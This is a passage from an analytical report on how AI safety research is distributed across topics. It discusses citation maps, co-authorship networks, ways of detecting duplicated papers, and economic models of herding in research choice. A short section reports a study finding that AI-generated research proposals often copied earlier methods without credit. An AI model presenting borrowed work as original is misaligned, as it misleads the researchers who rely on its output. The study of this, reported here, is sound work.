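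The largest cluster was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. It contained 29% of all the papers and 72% of those on robustness. CSET suggests that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Cluster sizes cannot show whether such herding occurred, and the topic's later history is better evidence.

The choice of keywords probably exaggerated the topic's dominance. The robustness list included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", but not "distributional shift", the usual term for conditions that differ from those in a model's training. Toner and Acharya sensibly left that term out because researchers use it throughout machine learning, but the search was then bound to find work on attacks more reliably than work on ordinary changes in conditions.

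The 40% rule also favours topics that have their own cluster. A safety paper in a cluster mostly about language processing would not count, however relevant. The study excluded one such cluster of 548 papers, though some examined how models represent language. If new safety topics often begin as small parts of other fields, this method will miss them and make safety research look more concentrated than it is.

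Another cluster, with 1,268 papers, covered the risks and future of AI more generally. It included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned broad worries about AI into technical research problems. The cluster's most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular forecast of machines surpassing human intelligence. CSET described this cluster separately because it did not focus on any of the three technical areas. Grouping papers by citations therefore separated much of the discussion about AI risk from the research that might reduce it.

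### Why cluster sizes are hard to compare over time

CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their eight clusters but before they published. Those clusters no longer existed in their original form, so they listed the closest match to each in the new map. Later updates changed the clusters again, and by December 2023 the map had over 85,000 (CSET, 2023). In December 2025, ETO changed the clustering method. Clusters had previously been based on citations alone, and sometimes combined very different subjects because one article happened to cite another. The new clusters also use text similarity, and ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that they do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

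Comparing cluster sizes from different versions of the map can therefore be very misleading. If an update had split the 4,406 papers on adversarial examples into 2,500 on attacks and 1,906 on defences, the largest robustness cluster would have shrunk by 43% without anyone changing topic. Comparing CSET's eight clusters with the 18 in ETO's *Who cares about trust?* would not make sense either, because that study covers trustworthy AI and identifies relevant papers differently.

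One solution is to keep a single set of clusters and count the papers in each by publication year. Toner and Acharya did this and found almost no robustness papers before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a surge from about 2017. But fixed clusters reflect today's divisions between topics. A topic once seen as separate may have since merged into a larger one, and its early papers will be counted under the larger topic. Another option is to cluster the papers available in each year separately, using the same method, and track how individual papers move between clusters. This can show topics splitting and merging, although the algorithm itself will cause some of the movement.

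ETO's *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, has more than 91,000 clusters and draws on a corpus of over 287 million publications. Its AI safety filter by default selects clusters where at least 10% of articles from the past five years are relevant to the subject. ETO's *Documentation* for the map says it shows research at a single point in time and is not suitable for tracing how a field's ideas or participants have changed. ETO's *Documentation* for the public dataset, which was first released in July 2026, gives the same warning, but researchers can now save a copy of the data to compare with later versions.

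A bigger problem for a young field is that ETO keeps the current map's clusters stable by defining them using only papers more than 1,000 days old, and some papers must be more than four years old. It then adds newer papers to the existing clusters. The last full clustering was in 2025, so papers from 2024 onwards, which make up most of the field, had no role in defining the clusters. These papers appear only in clusters defined by older research, and a topic that began in 2024 cannot have its own cluster. ETO also removes clusters with fewer than 50 papers and reassigns their papers.

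This makes rapid growth hard to interpret. One current cluster, "Security and Safety of Language Models", has a growth rating of 99.97, which puts it among the 50 fastest-growing clusters on the map, according to ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*. Research on the subject has clearly grown fast, but the cluster may also include papers on several new topics that will be split into separate clusters at the next full update. Its growth is therefore poor evidence that researchers are concentrating on one question.

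### Follow-on engagement

Citation networks can also show whether researchers who build on the same work pay attention to one another. Follow-on engagement is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. For example, five papers that cite the same study form ten pairs. If one paper cites the other in two of those pairs, the rate is 20%.

If five papers cite the same study but not one another, the network looks like a star with that study at the centre, whereas frequent citations among the five make it look more like a web. Hao and colleagues found that engagement was 22% lower around natural science papers that used AI than around those that did not. This is a relative difference, so a rate of 10%, for example, would fall to 7.8%. They call the star-shaped groups "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular topic but interact little.

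One interpretation is that these researchers are working in parallel without knowing it. They all read the famous paper, miss one another's follow-ups, and may answer the same question several times. Hao and colleagues favour this view, partly because a few of the pairs that didn't cite each other were very similar.

The other interpretation is that the famous paper offers a tool with many uses. A biologist and a geologist might both cite a paper on neural networks and have no reason to cite each other. The study found some support for this: papers that cited an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of subjects than papers that cited a non-AI one, with a knowledge extent 3.46% larger. The greater difference in subject between typical non-citing pairs also supports it. Both interpretations may be right in different cases, so a low engagement rate is a reason to read the papers but does not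 by itself show redundancy.

Popularity can also lower the rate. If 20 papers cite the same work, each could easily cite all the earlier ones, but 1,000 papers form 499,500 pairs. Even if every paper cited 20 others in the group, citations would connect only about 4% of those pairs. AI papers in the study received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, so a fair comparison has to match papers by how often others cite them. It also has to allow for timing, because two teams that finish in the same month can hardly cite each other.

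Both problems would be serious in AI safety, where a few papers attract much of the attention and most of the literature is under three years old. The 22% figure covers only natural science, but a similar study could take pairs of safety papers that cite the same work, keep only the pairs published at least a year apart, and compare groups of similar size. Someone would still need to check whether the non-citing papers asked the same question.

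### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is a stronger sign of contact than a citation, since people can cite work they have barely read. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The 6,442 papers in their study have 20,690 authors, but the network includes only the 4,564 who wrote at least two of them. They labelled each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from their safety list rather than their ethics list, and labelled each author by combining the author's papers.

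They then measured homophily, the share of links that connect people in the same camp, and found it was 83.1%. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations take place within either safety or ethics.

That figure probably exaggerates the divide, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Under the study's definitions, a purely safety author has no papers with ethics keywords and a purely ethics author has none with safety keywords, so the two cannot have written a paper together. Any link across the divide must involve at least one of the 2,328 authors with both kinds of keyword, whom the researchers apparently sorted into one group or the other. These authors make up 51% of the network, so the two communities do not appear to be isolated from each other.

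Co-authors would often have matching labels even if every paper's subject were random. Suppose each author has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author is labeled by the subject of most of their papers. If two authors share one paper, each has a 75% chance of getting that paper's label, so their labels match 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two authors who share no papers.

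The study's second network avoids this problem. It links any two papers that share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own text. Homophily is 71.2% in this network. With nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, random links would give about 50%, so researchers do tend to stay with one subject, but the divide is smaller than the headline figure suggests. This result depends on labels that other researchers might dispute, as Silva and Oduro did for most of the safety papers they checked.

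Roytburg and Miller also looked for people who connect the safety and ethics camps. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of safety and ethics authors, then counted how many chains passed through the best-connected people. They compared the results with two null models. The first shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors without changing the network. The second randomises who each author's collaborators are but keeps the number the same.

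| Share of chains passing through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Randomised links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing 200 well-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but these results count authors, so the top 5% is about 228 people. They carry 88.1% of the chains between safety and ethics and 86.4% of those between two random groups, so almost all of the dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network rather than of the divide. The comparison with randomised links shows that the network relies on its central members more than their numbers of collaborators alone would explain.

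Roytburg and Miller call the connections extremely fragile because, when they remove well-connected people, the share carried by top authors drops faster than in the null models. Their published figures show the opposite for the top 5%. Removing 200 authors reduced the top 5%'s share by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with randomised links.

The share of researcher pairs that are connected is better evidence for a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected, so ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for within-camp pairs is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

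Other fields also depend heavily on small bridges between research areas. In Grauwin and colleagues' map of complex systems research, a subfield that analyses gene activity had only 2.3% of the papers on neural networks but accounted for 46.3% of the connections between neural networks and biology. They call such areas "trading zones", a historian's term for places where different scientific cultures develop enough shared language to work together.

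*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, applies the same term to AI safety. The students built a network from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. The students also measured assortativity, which is positive when institutions mostly work with others of the same type and negative when they mostly work with different types. It was 0.087, close to zero, so companies, universities and non-profits had little overall tendency to work with institutions of their own type.

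This is consistent with the divide between safety and ethics, because the post studies connections within safety. A single shared author can join two large groups that otherwise don't work together, so a connected network can include people who are not in close contact. The students did find separate clusters of academic and company authors.

Authors with more than one affiliation appear to keep the network connected. They are under 10% of all authors but over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lie on the shortest paths between other authors. Part of this could be due to output, since someone with ten papers has more chances to list a second affiliation, and more co-authors, than someone with one.

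The choice of papers matters even more. The students started with landmark papers and checked their list against four expert reading lists to represent what researchers see as the field's core works. Famous papers tend to have well-connected authors, so a network of them may look more unified than the field is. One commenter recommended adding papers from fellowship programmes, including about 185 linked to MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Fellows may list their universities as affiliations, which could explain some of those universities' prominence in the network. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be a useful check.

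Large author lists can distort such networks too. A paper with 10 authors creates 45 links, compared with one for a paper with two. The students gave each link less weight as the number of authors grew, but their formula still gives the larger paper 15 times as much total weight. ISKO points out that some people also receive credit for work they barely contributed to, while others do substantial work without being listed as authors. Such cases make some people look more central than they are and leave others out of the network.

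### Diversity or unnoticed duplication

Two communities might study how to detect deception in language models without ever citing each other. If they use different methods, their separation helps preserve both approaches and makes it less likely that one mistake will spread to everyone. If they then reach the same answer independently, other researchers have good reason to consolidate around it. But the two communities might instead be running the same experiments without knowing it.

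Citation and co-authorship networks show who cites or works with whom, but not what they found. A lack of links between papers is therefore ambiguous, though comparing the texts of papers that do not cite each other can help identify possible duplicates. Close links are just as ambiguous, because people who cite one another heavily may be checking one another's results or simply following a fashion.

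Researchers' reasons for citing also complicate these measures. In one theory, scientists cite work to acknowledge intellectual debts; in another, they cite prominent authors to make their own claims more persuasive. ISKO's review of both theories notes that standard methods treat every citation alike, including brief mentions and criticism. Two papers that cite the same ten interpretability studies will have high coupling even if one extends a method from those studies and the other argues that the method does not work. Papers that cite the same famous work out of habit will also look more similar than their research questions are.

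Missing references, by contrast, usually lower coupling. Suppose a database independently misses half the references on each list. A shared work then counts only if the database recorded it for both papers, which happens a quarter of the time. The number of shared references falls by about 75%, but the average list length falls by only 50%, so coupling drops by about half. Papers A and B from the earlier example would score about 0.25 instead of 0.5. Coupling also falls if one paper cites a preprint, another cites the conference version, and the database treats them as different works.

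Citation networks are especially likely to omit forum posts. The posts often link to sources in the text instead of listing references, and ETO's corpus draws mainly on academic databases and arXiv, not forums. This would most affect work on alignment foundations, much of which comes from the Alignment Forum. Two papers could take their central idea from the same post and still have no recorded reference in common. Company research can also be missing. The OpenAlex records that Strauss and colleagues used lacked Anthropic's papers, so a network built from them would have missed every link that ran through the company's work.

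## Searching for duplicated work directly

A topic's share of the field is the same whether its papers are all different or mostly repeats. Text maps and citation networks can help locate possible duplication, but confirming it requires comparing the papers themselves.

A direct test compares pairs of papers by question, method, data and result. Suppose two papers address the same question, whether a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) works on several models. What the second paper adds then depends on how its method, data and result compare with those of the first.

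| Method | Data | Result | What the second paper probably adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Same | Independent support for the answer |
| Same | Different | Same | Evidence that the answer holds more widely |
| Same | Same | Different | A sign that one paper contains an error, or that the method is unreliable |
| Same | Same | Same | A useful check the first time, and little after that |

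The 2,328 safety papers in the conference count form 2.7 million pairs. Comparing them all by hand would take one reader about 450,000 hours at ten minutes a pair, so software has to narrow the list and people then have to check the pairs it selects.

### How one conference searched for duplicates

*AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for duplicated work at AAAI, a large general AI conference. The organisers wanted to catch authors who had submitted the same work twice, but the procedure could also be used to find teams that had unknowingly repeated each other's work.

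The conference had 22,423 submissions under review, which form about 251 million pairs. Two embedding models scored how similar the titles and abstracts were, and the organisers kept the 400 closest matches for each paper. Of these pairs, 17,170 had at least one author in common. The organisers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare the full texts of nearly all of those 17,170 pairs and score their overlap from 0 to 5. There were 41 pairs that scored 5 and 257 that scored 4. Three people read the worst cases, and the organisers rejected a paper only if all three agreed. These checks, together with similar ones against nine other conferences and journals, led to 141 rejections.

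Ordinary peer review had already eliminated 20 of the 41 pairs with the top score, and the organisers' human check confirmed a violation in only 12 of the other 21. People rejected some papers from pairs that GPT-5 had scored as low as 2, so the model missed some cases too. The organisers believe the true number of duplicate submissions is in the thousands. That is possible, because GPT-5 read only 100 of the 5,721 most similar pairs shared with NeurIPS, but it gave only 539 pairs with shared authors a 4 or a 5.

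Similarity between abstracts only weakly predicted similarity between papers. The correlation between the abstract score and GPT-5's score for the full text was about 0.5. Some authors described the same solution in different words and reported identical results for algorithms with different names. Others submitted two papers with slightly different solutions to the same problem, tested on the same data, without mentioning one paper in the other.

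For comparison, the organisers also ran GPT-5 on 18,250 very similar pairs with no author in common, and only 41 of these scored 4 or 5. The instructions asked GPT-5 whether the authors were trying to cheat the conference's rules, so two teams who had innocently done the same experiment should have received a low score. The low count therefore doesn't show that accidental duplication is rare. Someone could rerun the search with instructions to compare the papers' questions, methods, data and results, but the AAAI organisers had no reason to.

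### Very similar papers that do not cite each other

Hao and colleagues made a far larger but less close comparison, of 590 million pairs of natural science papers, each pair citing the same earlier work. They measured only how far apart the two papers' embeddings are.

The median distance was 18.11% larger for pairs of papers that did not cite each other. Part of that difference comes from the embedding model, which was trained partly on citations. But the minimum distance was 76.51% smaller for non-citing pairs, even though the model's training should have placed citing pairs closer together.

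Two papers that build on the same work and have almost the same abstract ought to mention each other. If neither does, this suggests that the teams didn't know their work overlapped.

The larger number of non-citing pairs explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If papers were scattered at random in ten dimensions, 10.4 times as many pairs would typically make the closest pair only about 21% closer. The effect would be smaller in more dimensions.

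A minimum is a fragile statistic, however, because it can depend on a single pair. That pair might be two papers published in the same month, two database records of one paper (which would share an abstract and references but not cite each other), or two papers that use the same standard wording to report on different samples. Even if the pair is a true duplicate, the minimum does not show how many others there are.

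The next step would be to have people read a few hundred of the closest non-citing pairs and count how many contain the same work. Hao and colleagues did not report doing this, so their result is best used to find possible duplicates.

### Measures from medicine and the history of discoveries

Medical researchers have worried about redundant studies for longer, partly because an unnecessary trial can harm patients. One of their measures, the corrected covered area, applies to systematic reviews, which try to collect all the studies on a question. It shows how far several reviews cover the same studies:

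CCA = (N − r) / (r × c − r)

Here c is the number of reviews, r is the number of different studies they include, and N is the total number of inclusions, counting a study three times if it appears in three reviews. Subtracting r removes each study's first appearance. The result is the share of possible repeat appearances that occur.

For example, if three reviews of jailbreak research include six, five and four papers, with ten different papers among them, then N is 15 and the corrected covered area is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 25%. Medical researchers usually call overlap above 15% very high.

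With only two reviews, the formula gives the number of shared studies divided by the number of different studies, which computer scientists call the Jaccard index. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) reports this index for surveys of computer science research, so the field can be compared with medicine. It found that surveys on similar topics had an index below 0.3 before 2022 and above 0.5 afterwards. By the medical standard, the overlap between the recent surveys is very high.

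The comparison used only a few surveys from each year, though, and recent surveys often cover new topics with a short list of papers that everyone has to cite. It also measures repetition among surveys rather than among experiments. If five surveys cover the same 100 experiments, four of the surveys may be redundant even though the experiments could all be different.

Another medical measure is the share of relevant earlier trials that a new trial cites. Robinson and Goodman (2011) calculated this share for trials that later researchers had pooled in the same analysis, which meant that the trials addressed much the same question. The median was 21%, and the typical trial cited two earlier ones however many existed. Trial researchers may have known about some of the uncited work and left it out, but a trial is more likely to be unnecessary if they ignored most of the existing evidence.

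AI safety has few pooled analyses of this kind, so someone would first have to decide which papers address the same question. Grouping papers by shared benchmark would be a reasonable start. If 12 earlier papers had tested attacks on the same benchmark and a new one cited three of them, its citation rate would be 25%. The count should leave out papers released in the month or two before the new one, because its team could not reasonably have read them.

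Historians and sociologists of science study simultaneous discoveries, in which separate teams reach the same result at about the same time. One way to find them is to look for papers by different authors, published within about a year of each other, that later papers nearly always cite side by side. Later authors treat such papers as sources for the same claim, which is much better evidence of duplicated work than similar abstracts. Like other uses of co-citation, though, this method is little help with recent papers.

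A duplication rate is also hard to interpret because some duplicates add more than others. If two teams make the same discovery at the same time without knowing about each other, their agreement is independent evidence that the result is right. A third team that repeats the experiment two years later because it has not read either paper adds much less.

### Evidence from AI safety

No study has estimated what share of AI safety papers duplicate earlier work. The closest evidence is about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models.

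Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five benchmarks of prompts that might lead a model to give a harmful answer. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. They embedded the prompts, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and used k-means to sort them into six categories of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and illegal weapons. The benchmarks emphasized different harms. The one from the company Gretel focused heavily on privacy, and WildGuardMix had more prompts about self-harm.

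Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score to judge how well the categories were separated. For each prompt, a is the average distance to other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to prompts in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A prompt with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 0.5, and a prompt on the border between two clusters scores about 0. The average score was 0.470, so the categories were fairly distinct.

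This score measures the separation between kinds of harm, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of overlap between benchmarks. If all five benchmarks contained the same prompts, the six clusters would be just as far apart and the score would hardly change. The score is also somewhat inflated, because Bennion and colleagues tried several embedding models and settings and chose a combination with one of the highest scores. Prompt length may also have affected the clusters, since the median prompt length was over 700 characters in two benchmarks and between 55 and 136 in the other three.

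A better test of redundancy would check, for each prompt in one benchmark, whether another benchmark contains a prompt for nearly the same thing. It would also need to cover more benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210.

Two benchmarks with similar prompts could still give different results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act by using tools such as email or a web browser. Research teams had built these benchmarks largely independently since 2023, and the risks they covered overlapped. The paper then ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The result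 was 0.10, so there was no sign of agreement.

The different rankings suggest that the benchmarks are not just repeating one another, but the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk. A model could easily be good at resisting hidden instructions in a web page and bad at refusing to help a criminal. Li and colleagues did not show that benchmarks for the same risk disagree. If such benchmarks do disagree, the cause could be noise, in which case the field would need to repeat its tests more.

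For jailbreaks and interpretability, the evidence consists of complaints and examples. Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* argues that jailbreaks are becoming a new ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years to raise their scores, and that they do little to improve understanding of models' security. This is an expert's reading of the literature, with no count of repeated results. A pairwise search might not support it. If fifty papers each introduce a slightly different attack, the search would flag none of them, because they are not duplicates. The fiftieth may still add almost nothing, which is closer to a problem of crowding than of duplication.

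Confirming that one jailbreak result repeats another is also difficult, because researchers use different prompts, model versions, and ways of judging whether an answer is harmful. Two papers that report success rates of 60% and 80% may have found the same thing.

*EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises safety researchers for paying too little attention to related work outside their community. One reader agreed and suggested another possible case, though without having looked closely. Causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of what happens inside a model, seemed to this reader closely related to earlier work by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another reader thought "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong for some of the post's examples. Because readers can disagree like this, a search needs several judges and a written definition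 of what counts as the same work.

A study of the whole field would do better to sample papers than pairs. Duplicates are so rare among pairs that a random sample of 400 pairs might well contain none, and that result would still be compatible with about 20,000 duplicate pairs among the 2.7 million. Specialists could take 200 random papers and search for earlier work that answered each paper's question in the same way. If they found it for 20 papers, the estimated rate of duplication would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. They would need to search beyond conference papers, because the people who complain about overlooked work say it is in forums, company reports and neighbouring fields.

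### Research generated by AI

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) used a design like this on research ideas and papers written by AI. They gave 13 specialists in language processing a total of 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals and 14 were examples that other researchers had published to show what their systems could do. They told the specialists to assume that each document might be plagiarised and to look for the source.

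The specialists judged that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) either matched an existing method step by step or took a large part of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi contacted the original researchers, who confirmed 12 of the cases (24%). With only 50 documents, the true rate of confirmed cases for this kind of system could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The specialists did not run the same search on human-written papers, so the result doesn't show that people would do better.

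The specialists' instructions made a large difference. In an earlier study, reviewers asked only to rate proposals found AI-generated ones more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi's specialists examined the four AI proposals published as examples in that study and confirmed substantial copying in two. Asking experts whether an idea seems new is therefore a poor test of duplication.

Automated checks did badly too. The system that produced the proposals searched for similar papers and discarded about 1% of its proposals as too close to existing work. Every document that later received the worst score had passed such a check.

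The same system also produced many near-duplicates. In its original form, it generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 (5%) remained after near-duplicates were removed. When Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic, 138 remained. Generating eight times as many ideas therefore yielded less than 1.5 times as many distinct ones. If many research teams ask similar models for ideas on the same safety topic, some will probably get the same suggestions.

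Most of the proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now far behind the best systems, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes AI agents that share their papers through a common archive, provides similar evidence. Its developers inspected the results by hand and concluded that the better discoveries had some novelty but were mostly variations on existing algorithms. Such variations may add little, even though they are not duplicates.

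Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), experts rated plans from more elaborate AI systems and gave those on AI and technology an average of 4 out of 5 for novelty. The paper treats this as evidence that such systems plagiarise less, but it includes no automated comparison with existing papers, and high novelty ratings had already proved misleading in the earlier work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that some ideas from The AI Scientist, a system that carries out research projects from idea to finished paper, may be reinventions, and that the system needs better search tools to detect them.

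AI has also made it much easier to write more papers, and arXiv has responded by limiting submissions. Since 1 October 2026, it has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The archive received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

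arXiv says some of this growth is redundant. It has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles (Gault, 2026). But it has not published an estimate of their number, and a doubling of submissions could also mean that researchers are getting more done. Avasthi objects to the two-paper limit for that reason. It makes people who use AI to go from question to result in days wait to submit, and even rejected papers count towards it.

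The limit will make trends in AI safety harder to interpret. A team that would have posted four thin papers in a month may now combine them into two, spread them among its members, or put some on a forum or company website. In each case, the number of arXiv papers on a topic could fall without any change in the research. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for many of the low-quality papers. Counts of authors should therefore be less affected than counts of papers, and anyone comparing topics before and after October 2026 should report both.

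## What theories of research choice predict

Counts, maps and citation networks show which topics researchers work on, but not why they chose them. Philosophers and economists have modelled how people make that choice. In some of their models, an uneven spread of researchers across topics is the best use of a limited number of people, while in others, sensible people gather on the wrong topic.

### Why the best allocation is often uneven

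Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. If model building was the only method that would have worked, nobody finds the structure. The community would have done better if a few chemists had built models, even though each of them would have been choosing the method that looked less likely to work.

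The right number of people depends on what Kitcher calls return functions, which give a method's chance of success when n people work on it. One of his examples is:

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional person adds less than the one before. If N people are available and the two methods can't both succeed, the best number for the first method is:

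n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Take an invented field of 100 researchers, where p is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second.

| k | Best split | Chance of success with the best split | With an even split | With everyone on the first method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100–0 | 24% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 85–15 | 39% | 35% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 67–33 | 59% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 53–47 | 89% | 89% | 60% |

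When people make slow progress (k = 0.005), spreading them evenly is worse than putting them all on one method. When progress is fast, an even split is nearly ideal. The effective number of topics for the best split, calculated from squared shares, ranges from 1 to almost 2. An even spread is therefore not a benchmark for a healthy field. The right amount of concentration depends on each method's prospects and how quickly extra people advance it, which paper counts don't measure.

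Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, then progress speeds up and eventually levels off. If a field is too small for even one such method to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the more promising one. A young field could easily be that small.

Kitcher considers whether researchers would find the best split without anyone directing them. He supposes that they all want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will leave the popular method because it has too many competitors. If each method's chance of success rises quickly as people join, the numbers settle roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects, which would be about 67–33 in the invented field. Researchers' desire for the prize can therefore preserve a minority approach that a purely truth-seeking community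 would have dropped.

It can also leave too few people on that approach. With k = 0.02, the prize-seekers settle at about 91–9 instead of 67–33, and the field's chance of success falls from 59% to 55%. Another researcher would then add 0.2 percentage points to that chance on the first method and 0.5 on the second, so the first method is crowded. This happens without anyone imitating others or misjudging the odds, so crowding alone is not evidence of herding.

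Everyone in a large community can get stuck on one method if the alternative needs a critical mass of researchers, because a researcher who switches alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Building on Kitcher's work, the philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule on the grounds that it gives researchers an incentive to divide their work efficiently. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence makes strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the rule discourages researchers from checking them. A field that follows the rule may have little redundancy but also too few useful checks.

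Not all philosophers accept that such models justify variety for its own sake. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examine a well-known model in which some scientists deliberately seek new approaches. They argue that this strategy is not necessarily the best, and that the model's creators had not shown that dividing the labour helps science.

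### A cascade between two research agendas

Kitcher assumes that researchers all know how promising each method is. In practice, each person has only a little evidence and can see what others have chosen. Economists have shown that this can lead a whole group to make the wrong choice even if everyone reasons perfectly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one exception happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person follows general opinion and goes to A too. That choice reveals nothing about the second person's information, so the third person is in the same position, and everyone ends up at A. Banerjee mentions academics choosing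 a "hot" topic as another case where people are influenced by others' choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed a similar model that makes the chance of a mistake easy to calculate. Suppose researchers choose in turn between two agendas, A and B. A is better, but at the start the two seem equally good to everyone. Each researcher has a private signal, such as a small pilot experiment, that points to the better agenda 70% of the time. Researchers can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

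The first researcher follows their own signal. If the second researcher's signal agrees with that choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second researcher flips a coin.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.595 |
| Both B | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.210 |

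Suppose the first two researchers both chose A and the third researcher's signal favours B. Two choices of A are about three times as likely if A is better as if B is better (0.595 / 0.195 = 3.05). The third researcher's own signal multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.7, which leaves them at 1.3 to 1 in favour of A. The third researcher therefore chooses A whichever signal they receive. Because that choice reveals nothing about their signal, the fourth researcher is in the same position and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choosers and ignore their own evidence.

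If the first two researchers chose differently, their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the cascade eventually settles on B is therefore the chance of two Bs divided by the chance that the first two agree:

0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247

About one cascade in four settles on the worse agenda. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps only slightly. If researchers pooled their signals, the majority of 11 signals would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 less than once in 10,000. Cascades waste this information, and they start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten choices is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

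The exact figure depends on the rule for ties. If researchers broke ties by following their own signals instead of flipping coins, only 16% of cascades would be wrong. In *Simple model of herd behaviour, a comment*, Morone (2008) found that the tie-breaking rules in Banerjee's model did not dramatically change the overall probability of herding.

A respected leader can make matters worse. Suppose the first researcher's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. When their signals conflict, the second researcher defers to the first instead of flipping a coin. Everyone after them also defers to the first, so the whole field relies on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, notes that the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse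 order of seniority, which limits this kind of influence.

Real researchers can read one another's papers as well as count them, so a cascade is most likely where people choose before there are results to read, or where they can't judge the results themselves. The second condition is common. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) point out that few physicists can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory, and expect a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

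### Why sharing results may not be enough

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that publishing results as well as choices does not always solve the problem, because the available evidence depends on what people choose to test.

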